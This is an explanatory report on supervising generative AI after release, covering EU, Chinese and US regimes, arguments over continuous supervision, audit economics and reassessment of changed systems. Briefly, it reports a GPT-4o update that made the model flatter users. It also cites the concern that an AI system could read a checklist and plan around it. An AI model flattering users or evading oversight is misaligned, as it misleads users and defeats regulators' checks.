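# Supervising generative AI after release: how regulators find risks and act on them

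## What regulators supervise once a generative AI system is released

Generative AI systems are software products that produce text, images, audio, video or program code on request. ChatGPT is the best known. Supervising them after release means continuing oversight by public officials, who can demand information from the companies involved and decide what to do with it. Much of this oversight is new. The European Union's authorities began enforcing its 2024 AI Act only in August 2026. China has kept a public register of generative AI services since 2024. In the United States, individual states are largely responsible for supervision.

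Regulators continue to supervise generative AI systems after release because companies keep changing them and because some faults appear only in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that pre-release tests alone are a poor guide to how AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, will behave in operation.

### Models, products and the companies behind them

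A generative model is a large network of numerical connections that has learned patterns from data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first spend weeks or months running billions or trillions of examples through the network, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes. They then train the model further on narrower data and reward the kinds of answer they want. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so an inspector cannot find a fault just by reading the code.

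The public seldom uses a model on its own. The report gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Any of these parts can fail even when the model has not changed. Developers can also change how the system behaves by training the model a little more or connecting it to a new database, without repeating the long first stage of training.

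EU law assigns duties by role. Under the definitions that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* reproduces, a provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. An insurer that buys access to a model and uses it to offer customers a chatbot under the insurer's name is the provider of that chatbot, while the model's maker remains the provider of the model. A town council that uses a ready-made assistant to draft letters is a deployer. A resident who types a question at home is a user in the everyday sense, but neither a provider nor a deployer.

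"General-purpose AI model" is the legal term for a model that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. It includes large generative models. The Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale.

### Approval, monitoring, supervision and enforcement

People often use "oversight" for four different activities. One is approval, which comes before release and determines whether a product may go on sale. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the European version, in which independent testing bodies assess high-risk systems before they reach the market. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. China's filing procedure also comes before launch.

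In post-market monitoring, the provider collects and studies data on how its own product performs. The provider knows more about the product's performance than any outsider because it holds the usage logs and customer complaints, but it also has a commercial reason to rate a fault as minor. EU law requires this monitoring for high-risk systems.

In supervision, public officials examine firms themselves. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, identifies two features: governments give supervisors powers to gather information and considerable discretion. An official may ask about a risk that breaks no rule, decide that the answer is good enough, and take no further action. Enforcement begins when the authority uses legal power to make a firm correct something, or penalises it. Much supervision never reaches that stage, so the number of fines is a poor measure of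 how much supervision takes place.

### One fault, followed through the cycle

Regulators supervise in a cycle of five steps. They receive a signal, check it, decide what it means, order a remedy, and use the result to adjust later scrutiny or the rules. The following case is invented.

A company sells a general chatbot, built on its own model, in twenty countries. In March it replaces the filter that blocks dangerous answers with a faster one. In April, staff at a Polish poison-information centre notice that three callers in two weeks mixed two cleaning products because the chatbot told them it was safe, and a staff member complains to the regulator. The complaint is a weak signal because nobody kept the exact wording of the questions, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time.

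The regulator first has to establish that the fault exists. An official puts the question to the live product several hundred times, in Polish and in English, varying the wording, and asks the provider for a list of every change since February. Suppose the dangerous answer appears in 4 per cent of the Polish attempts and none of the English ones, and the provider has no record of testing the new filter in Polish. The fault then probably lies in the system around the model, so another company's product built on the same model may not have it.

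After confirming a fault, the official still has to work out how serious it is. A 4 per cent failure rate on a question that few people ask might affect only a handful of people a year, and only the provider knows how many Polish users ask about cleaning products. The official also has to find a rule that applies. Bad household advice does not breach the duty to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, and it is not among the practices that the AI Act bans, so an EU official might have to turn to product-safety law or to the duties covering the underlying model. A regulator could reasonably close the file at this point.

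This regulator goes on to order the provider to restore the old filter for Polish users within two days and to test the new one in every language in which it sells the product. The official then runs the same questions again, because the provider's claim to have fixed the fault doesn't show that the answers have changed.

As a last step, the regulator plans an early review of this provider's next filter change and asks other providers which languages they test in. If several have the same gap, it can add a language test to its guidance. If this provider had found the fault and reported it unprompted, the regulator might have decided to inspect it less.

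The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its procedure under EU rules generally starts with a complaint or the Office's own suspicion, moves through requests for information and preliminary findings, and ends with a decision. Real cases skip some steps and return to earlier ones.

### The European Union: two levels and a staggered timetable

Which authority takes a case depends on who made the model and who made the product. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose AI models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) also made it the sole supervisor of systems that run on a model from the same provider or corporate group, and of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems whose model comes from the same provider or group, including AI in regulated products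 and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also supervise most other systems, while the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

Under these rules, the AI Office supervises ChatGPT. If a Danish travel agency builds a booking assistant on an OpenAI model and sells it under its own name, the Danish authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the underlying model. A Danish firm that only uses ChatGPT at work is a deployer, and the Danish authority supervises it. A single fault can therefore involve two authorities. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to take up the case. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and the provider can change the product many times in that period.

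National supervision under the AI Act started late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact, but Marcelin found only eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. When enforcement began that August, the European Commission noted in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that results would still depend on member states properly designating and funding these authorities.

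The duties also take effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last two, which come from the amending regulation and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a privacy and technology think tank.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy, the first bans |
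| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, the bans, the literacy duty and the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI |
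| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the uses that the Act lists |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of certain large-scale EU IT systems |

The amendments delayed the two main dates for the high-risk rules, by sixteen months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This leaves a gap for generative AI, because the duty of post-market monitoring applies to high-risk systems and so is in effect delayed too. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on that duty. In the meantime, EU officials work mainly with the duties on models, the transparency rules and the bans.

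The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission can also use laws other than the AI Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the platform X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared there, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

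### China: a register and a lead regulator

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a series of narrower measures, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, as lead authority. Other bodies keep their usual responsibilities. For example, the market regulator handles misleading claims about AI products, and the police handle AI-enabled fraud.

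The main instrument of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is filing. A company whose generative AI service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file it through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC then lists the service. An application that only calls a model already on the list needs a lighter registration with the local office. In its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so filings grew by two thirds in ten months and registrations more than doubled.

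The register shows which services exist and who is responsible for them, but it is a much weaker record of how they change. The notice lists 133 new filings and one amendment to an existing entry for September and October, although more than one filed service very likely changed significantly in those two months.

The CAC also acts against products that do not have their own entry on the register. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those with missing filings, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints. The Chinese law firm Merits & Tree reports in its monthly bulletin *人工智能月刊* (2026) that in the first phase of the campaign the regulator acted against more than 14,000 products and removed over six million items of unlawful content. The number of products is more than six times the number of entries on the register, so most of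 them cannot have had their own entry.

### The United States and the test institutes

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI (the most capable models), but California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in 2025. According to the July 2026 bulletin from Merits & Tree, the governor of Illinois has also signed an AI safety act. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can also sue AI companies under general consumer-protection law. They usually act through the courts after harm or deception has come to light, so their role is closer to enforcement than to supervision as Wills describes it. Federal agencies can also apply their existing powers to AI. The same bulletin lists a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, on the manipulation of AI outputs.

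Government test institutes have technical expertise but no authority over companies. The United Kingdom set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 to study advanced AI. The institute examines models and can flag a possible risk and check it with more technical skill than many regulators have, but only another authority could order a company to change or withdraw a model. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards, arguing that companies' safety commitments in Britain are voluntary.

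## The case for continuous supervision and the case against it

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes two powers that test institutes lack, the power to gather information and the discretion to act on it. The first lets officials obtain non-public material without opening a formal investigation. They can read internal risk assessments, interview staff at any level, sit in on meetings and ask for more data when an answer puzzles them. Discretion lets them choose whether to give informal advice, require a company to change a practice, delay a launch or begin enforcement. Officials need both powers, because without discretion they can only check whether companies have met fixed requirements, and without access they have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

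A court that applies a fixed rule waits until someone brings a case, then looks back at what the defendant did and decides whether that conduct broke the rule. Unlike a supervisor, it cannot contact a company just because a chart in a safety report looks odd.

One-off licensing focuses officials' attention on a single moment before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill, as a full licensing regime under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The rival SAFE AI Act relies more on continuing duties. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading companies, under government oversight, and would include emergency authority to stop a dangerous model, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*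 (2026). A government can also combine licensing with supervision. Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision, and would let officials revoke a licence in an extreme case.

Supervision is more continuous the more often officials receive information. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and officials meet bank staff from the board down. The most intensive form, which its advocates call dedicated continuous supervision, also gives each firm its own team of supervisors. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Only finance and nuclear power use this form in full. It is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents are very damaging and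 there are few firms to watch. Nuclear inspectors keep offices inside power plants, whereas bank supervisors can do most of their work remotely. AI supervisors probably could too, except when they need to examine a model's internals without the weights leaving the company's premises.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills concludes that supervising companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets all three conditions.

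### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for continuous supervision starts from the claim that nobody can list all of a system's risks before release. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) gives the reasons. A system may perform differently in a new setting or once someone connects it to a web browser. Two AI systems may interact in ways that nobody anticipated. Exam-style tests of a model reveal little about its effects on a whole society. These points are hard to dispute, but plenty of faults are foreseeable. An ordinary rule requiring tests in every language in which a product is sold would probably have caught the fault in the invented cleaning-advice case. Unforeseeable risks are a reason for someone to keep watching after release, but they do not settle whether that should be a public official or the provider.

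The argument for an official is that the provider knows more than the state and does not always share what it knows. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* gives two recent examples. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and it has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that lawmakers have no meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do (ARI 2026).

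Legal access would narrow this gap but not close it. Stein and Dunlop point out that developers have only partial information, because they hold data on use but often have not assessed the effects. A supervisor with full access to a developer's documents may find that nobody has measured the effect it is asking about, and will then have to order a study. Authorities also do not always ask for information. PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, reported on a survey that included 130 central banks and financial regulators. Only 24 per cent of authorities collected data on the industry's use of AI, and 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. Financial supervisors already have wide powers to demand information, so a lack of legal power is unlikely to be the main reason.

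Another argument for continuous supervision is that fixed rules age quickly. Legislators have often judged how dangerous a model is by the computing power used to train it. This worked while progress came mainly from pretraining, the long first stage of training, because only big companies could afford it and outsiders could roughly see who was doing it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that if progress comes from somewhere else, regulators may face more companies using less predictable methods. The argument holds well for rules about technical methods but is weaker for rules about results. For example, a ban on sexual deepfakes of real people applies regardless of how the software makes them.

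Supervision has the same problem, because a statute still has to define whom officials supervise. Wills suggests computing power as a starting threshold, a measure that may go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead have the law cover large developers as companies, whatever models they build. A company's size is easier to observe than the importance of a training method, but a small firm with a clever method could still fall outside the law.

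The last of the four premises, that officials with access and discretion will do better than the alternatives, is the least secure. Wills points to aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection as fields where governments supervise firms that know more than they do. That doesn't prove supervision works, since governments may have adopted it for political reasons after a disaster. Stein and Dunlop offer some evidence on results from other fields. They report that accident investigation by transport safety boards has sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow.

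Wills models the idea on banking, where supervision has a mixed record. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors examined banks one at a time and missed the danger in the links between them. Afterwards they introduced stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a hypothetical crisis, and began examining the same issue at several banks at once. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes using these methods, along with safety buffers and a shared reporting channel, for risks that build up inside several AI developers at the same time.

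Supervisors drew heavy blame again in spring 2023, when several American banks failed. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. Supervisors cannot aim to eliminate all risk, because that would cut off lending to households and businesses. It is therefore hard to say whether they failed or accepted a risk that the law allowed. An AI supervisor's performance would be even harder to judge, because model safety, unlike bank risk, has no agreed measure.

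Bank examinations are also too slow for a product that keeps changing, since one can occupy a team of up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that bank supervision developed within national borders, that model weights cannot be recalled once they are public, and that an AI system may be able to read a checklist and plan around it. A regulator copying the banking model would need additional measures to address each of these problems.

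### Objections and replies

Regulatory capture means that officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Wills concedes that supervision invites a mild form of it, in which officials defer too much to companies, especially where those companies pay far more than the state. Officials who spend years among engineers they admire at a firm may also start to think like them. Discretion gives a captured official more room to be lenient, and confidentiality hides that leniency, because a supervisor who drops an inquiry usually gives no public reason.

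Several remedies come from bank and nuclear supervision. An authority can reassign staff to a different firm at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and have another body review their work. Rotation would help less in AI because only three to six American companies work at the frontier, so an official could supervise all of them and still be dealing with the same small professional community.

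Industry can influence fixed rules too. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. Anthropic was trying to shape the law itself, with no supervisor involved. But critics could read the leaked draft and attack it within days, which they cannot do when a supervisor quietly decides to leave a company alone. Capture is a good reason to publish supervisory decisions, after a delay if necessary. It would be a reason to give up supervision only if the alternatives were free of capture.

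Discretion also lets officials treat similar companies differently. Wills lists the risks as arbitrary decisions, uncertainty about how to comply, and overzealous officials who hold up useful products. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reply in *From Principles to Rules* that the few frontier companies are rich enough to handle the uncertainty. That addresses the worry about cost but not the one about fairness, since a wealthy company can still be treated arbitrarily. Wills has a better answer, which is for officials to begin with informal guidance, escalate only if it fails, and be more lenient with companies that cooperate. The authority still has to say in advance what counts as cooperation, or officials could use leniency to favour particular companies.

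Continuous supervision could burden small firms, because dealing with a supervisor has a fixed cost that a large company barely notices. Legislators can limit this burden by tiering the duties. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act does this by size of developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* also suggests supervisory services that smaller developers could share. These measures work for companies that train models, but they don't address the much larger number of firms that build products on someone else's model, where many everyday faults arise. Dedicated supervisory teams for all of them would be unaffordable, so these firms will mostly face ordinary rules and occasional checks.

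Another objection is that liability is enough, because companies that have to pay for the harm they cause will take care without officials reading their documents. But negligence law generally makes a company pay only for harm it could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article on autonomous AI agents, expects developers to argue that the chain of events behind an injury was too novel or obscure to predict, and argues that courts should reject this excuse. If courts agree, liability will become a stronger deterrent, but it will still produce no information until someone has suffered harm and sued, and a company cannot pay out more than it has.

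### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) helps state more exactly when penalties after harm are sufficient. It separates the stage of development that a rule targets from the stage at which someone checks compliance, two choices that debates about regulation often treat as one. A check cannot come before the stage it concerns, which leaves six combinations.

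| What the rule targets | Check before training | Check after training, before release | Check after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and design | A licence depends on which data the firm plans to use | An assessor confirms that the firm kept to the permitted data | The regulator examines the data only once harm has appeared |
| The trained model | Impossible | The firm documents how the model reaches decisions | The regulator asks whether poor training caused a harmful result |
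| Real-world results | Impossible | Impossible | The regulator measures effects on different groups |

They are most interested in the middle row. An algorithm exists as a mathematical object before anyone uses it, so a regulator can test what the firm chose separately from the outcome. When people make decisions, they often have no complete policy that a regulator could inspect in advance.

Their worked example is a lender choosing between a risky and a cautious lending algorithm. (They include a third algorithm that neither side wants.) In good economic times, the risky algorithm earns the lender 6 and is worth 5 to the regulator, who values wider access to credit. In bad times, it earns the lender 2 and is worth −1 to the regulator. The cautious algorithm earns the lender 4 in good times and 1 in bad times, and is worth 2 to the regulator in both. A quarter of the time, the training data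 contain a warning that bad times are certain. When there is no warning, good times have a two-in-three chance and both sides prefer the risky algorithm. A warning makes the regulator prefer the cautious algorithm, but the lender still prefers the risky one.

Inspecting the lender's model and data costs the regulator an amount *c*. The other checks are free.

| Regime | Lender's expected profit | Regulator's expected benefit | Benefit if *c* = 1 |
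|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ban on the risky algorithm | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Severe penalty after any bad result | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Audit of every model before release | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c* | 1.75 |
| Same standard, audit only after a bad result | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 2.5 |

The severe penalty fails because it punishes the lender for bad luck. It replaces the lender's profit with a loss of 6 whenever bad times follow risky lending. Even without a warning, risky lending then has an expected payoff of (2/3 × 6) − (1/3 × 6) = 2, against 3 for cautious lending, so the lender gives up loans that the regulator wanted it to make. An audit avoids this by checking what the lender knew when it chose. If the lender makes the right choice in each case, the regulator's benefit before costs is (3/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 2) = 2.75.

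Whether that gain exceeds the cost of auditing depends on when the regulator audits. When *c* is 1, auditing every model leaves the regulator worse off than having no rules at all. Auditing only after a bad result is cheaper because such a result follows risky lending only a quarter of the time (3/4 × 1/3), and the threat of an audit is enough to make the lender comply. Every audit in the example therefore finds a lender that did nothing wrong. The regulator must still carry out the audits to keep the threat credible, so judging it by the number of violations it finds would make it look useless.

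Liability can also work very well in this example. Suppose the penalty only wipes out the profit, leaving the lender with 0 after a bad result. Without a warning, the lender gets 4 from risky lending and 3 from caution. With a warning, it gets 0 from risky lending and 1 from caution. The lender therefore does exactly what the regulator wants, and nobody pays for an audit. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge this but show that the result is fragile. If the warning still leaves, say, a 40 per cent chance of good times, risky lending brings the lender 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and caution only 2.2, so the lender takes the risk. The regulator would get 1.4 from that choice and 2 from caution. A somewhat larger penalty would restore the right incentive, but only if the lender has the money to pay it.

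Some of the model's assumptions fit generative AI poorly. The lender trains one algorithm and releases it once, whereas a chatbot provider may change its product every few weeks. The regulator in the example also sees every bad result at no cost. If dangerous advice goes unnoticed, no audit follows, and the threat of one won't deter the provider. A regime that audits only after bad results therefore needs a steady supply of warning signs and records of what the provider knew at each change, both of which continuous supervision can provide. Gillis and colleagues note that authorities in the EU may already assess a released system against duties that applied at earlier stages.

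A simplified description of a neural network is enough for an auditor if it distinguishes the risky choice from the cautious one. If the description misses that distinction and captures some other one, the audit is worthless. The regulator therefore has to know where its interests and the company's diverge before it chooses what to measure.

### Principles or detailed rules

How specific a requirement should be is a separate question from its timing. Schuett and colleagues compare a speed limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. The speed limit is a rule, so drivers know in advance what it permits and a camera can enforce it. The instruction is a principle, which works in fog as well as sunshine but requires someone to judge each case. For AI, a rule might require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, while a principle might say only that systems must be safe and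 secure. Rules are cheaper to enforce, but they can be too broad or too narrow and can encourage firms to look for loopholes, as in Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. Principles last longer and let companies devise better safety measures, but they create uncertainty and cost more to enforce.

They advise starting mainly with principles, having regulators and independent third parties closely watch how companies apply them, building up regulators' expertise quickly, and moving towards rules as good practice becomes clearer. Without close oversight, each company would interpret its own duties under the principles, which is close to self-regulation. This oversight would apply only to frontier developers and might include placing some officials permanently in the companies' offices.

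The advice rests on seven assumptions: that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety methods are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, that regulators lack expertise and information, that regulators can judge a company's safety measures more easily than they can prescribe them, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption about incentives counts against both principles and rules, because a company that puts profit before safety may interpret a principle to suit itself or obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

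They would favour a more rule-heavy approach if there were adequate safety measures that legislators could write down, if universities or others could improve those measures as effectively as developers can, and if legal certainty were a main aim of policy. American nuclear regulators took that route, starting with detailed rules written by in-house experts and adding principles later. That order suits a state that has the experts before it has the industry, but in AI most of the expertise is still in the companies.

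The law can set targets for some duties and specific rules for others. Methods for preventing misuse change quickly, so Schuett and colleagues would set a target, such as how well a model's safeguards must resist attempts to get round them, and let the developer choose the method. They think legislators can already write specific rules about what developers must report. Experience in Europe supports this view. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident.

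## When a changed system needs a new assessment

An assessment covers a product as it was when it was tested, and generative AI products change often. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Each update involved further training, and the updates often combined many smaller adjustments. Reassessing the whole product each time would be slow and expensive, but an assessment that never expired would soon be out of date. Regulators therefore need criteria for deciding which changes require a new assessment.

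### What can change, and what an outsider can see

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, sorts changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the people and procedures responsible for oversight. The users can also change.

| What changes | Example | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The provider trains the model further on user feedback | Different answers, and the weights themselves only if the provider publishes them |
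| Standing instructions (the "system prompt", which the provider adds to every conversation) | The provider tells a chatbot to be blunter | Different answers, and the text only if it is published or leaks |
| Filters | The provider installs a faster filter | More or fewer refusals |
| Connected tools and data | A chatbot gains web search or a new database | New features, but rarely a new data source |
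| Human oversight | A company assigns fewer staff to check decisions | Almost nothing |
| Users | People start asking an office assistant for personal advice | Surveys and complaints, while the provider has the usage logs |

A deliberate change has a date and someone responsible for it, so the provider can test it beforehand and undo it afterwards. Drift is a change in performance that nobody intended, often because the system's input data have changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with linked systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of a ward monitor's alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its model, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives estimates outside the range its vendor tested, and it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

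People can also start using an unchanged model for a new purpose. In another of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff, and some personnel staff start using it to compare job candidates. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, but it is unclear whether this casual use makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

AI agents make it harder to separate updates from drift, because some adapt while they work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that an agent does not legally become a new system when it adapts in ways the provider anticipated, but might if it learns after release in ways the provider neither foresaw nor tested. The provider has to define in advance how much the agent's behaviour may change, because otherwise nobody can measure whether it has changed too much.

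### Measuring a change from outside

Anyone can ask a service the same questions on two dates and compare the answers. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 per cent. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

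The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the results did not support many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's score on those had dropped from 98 to 2 per cent. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version was working out the answer, so the score depended on the mix of numbers in the test. The programming result had a similar explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as written, and the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

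The criticism undermines the claim about capability, but GPT-4's behaviour had still changed. A firm's product could have stopped working if it passed code written by GPT-4 straight to another program. A supervisor should therefore record changes in behaviour even when the model is as capable as before.

Measurement can also miss a change entirely. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Researchers have since tried to cover more kinds of behaviour at once. Rabanser and colleagues (2026), cited in Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), combine measures of qualities such as robustness and safety into one assessment of AI agents. A regulator also needs statistical tests to tell an unannounced change from ordinary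 variation between answers.

### The identity problem

After officials find a change, they must decide whether the old assessment still covers the product. Ferrario treats this as a question of identity, namely when an updated system is still the same system. The argument has six steps.

1. EU law attaches an assessment to a particular system. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the legal requirements for a stated purpose.
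2. The assessment holds only while the system remains the same one. Every update therefore calls for a judgement about sameness, even if nobody makes it openly.
3. Having the same parts cannot be the test, because people regularly replace the parts of an object and still regard it as the same object.
4. Two things identify a human-made object: what its makers designed it to do, and the standards that people expect it to meet in its setting. Ferrario takes this step from the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas.
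5. For an AI system, those standards are a set of commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation, which Ferrario calls its trustworthiness profile. A score can summarise how well the system meets them at a given time. This is its trustworthiness level.
6. A system therefore remains the same over time only if its function, its profile and its level all stay the same.

Ferrario finds most of this already in the AI Act. The system's stated purpose corresponds to the function, and the legal requirements correspond to the profile. Post-market monitoring checks whether the system still meets those requirements. The Act has no overall score and no rule for deciding whether two systems on the market at the same time count as the same one.

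Ferrario applies the argument to an imagined hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many older patients. The provider retrains the model nightly for about a month and adds constraints to reduce age bias and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Unless the provider had planned for the new constraints and explanations in advance, the clinicians are probably right under Ferrario's test, because these additions alter the system's profile.

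In a second example, one vendor offers two face-recognition systems to two airports. Both use the same open-source models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs more. Officials consider them the same product because passengers have to queue with either one. For Ferrario, whether they are the same depends on whether the vendor made a commitment about speed. The question also matters for supervision, because an authority that finds a fault in one product has to know whether its order covers a near-copy that another company sells under a different name.

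The argument is weakest in identifying what a system is for, which is the step that matters most for generative AI. Ferrario acknowledges that although ChatGPT has a clear technical function, generating text from prompts, people also use it as a therapist or a reviewer of scientific papers. An update could leave the technical function intact but make ChatGPT much worse in one of those roles.

Step 6 also looks too strict, because performance always varies a little. Ferrario proposes dividing the score into a few broad bands and considering a new assessment only when the system moves from one band to another. But a provider that chooses how to weight the score could let a gain in accuracy hide a loss of safety. A regulator would do better to set a separate minimum for each serious risk.

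Officials can ask which old test results still hold, and may not need to decide whether the changed system counts as a new one. CERRE explains that the Commission's general guide to EU product rules already allows something similar. Under the guide, a manufacturer that makes a major change to a product need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

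The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. Article 43(4) (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*) requires the new assessment even if the current deployer keeps using the system. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system.

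The Act is not entirely clear about how certain the effect must be. The definition requires that compliance "is affected", but *Recital 128* refers to a change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not impose duties. This difference in wording matters in practice because a provider often has to carry out much of the assessment it hoped to avoid to find out whether an update has affected compliance.

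CERRE shows how the test might work for a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a tool that analyses candidates' videos. Together these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. Smaller changes that could still affect who gets an interview are harder to classify. For example, the retailer might apply the system to all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the score that a candidate needs to reach the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

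Whether a changed system needs a new assessment often depends on what the provider wrote in the first one. Providers have a reason to describe a wide range of future changes, because they will then need fewer new assessments. The assessor therefore has to check that the provider has tested the range it describes.

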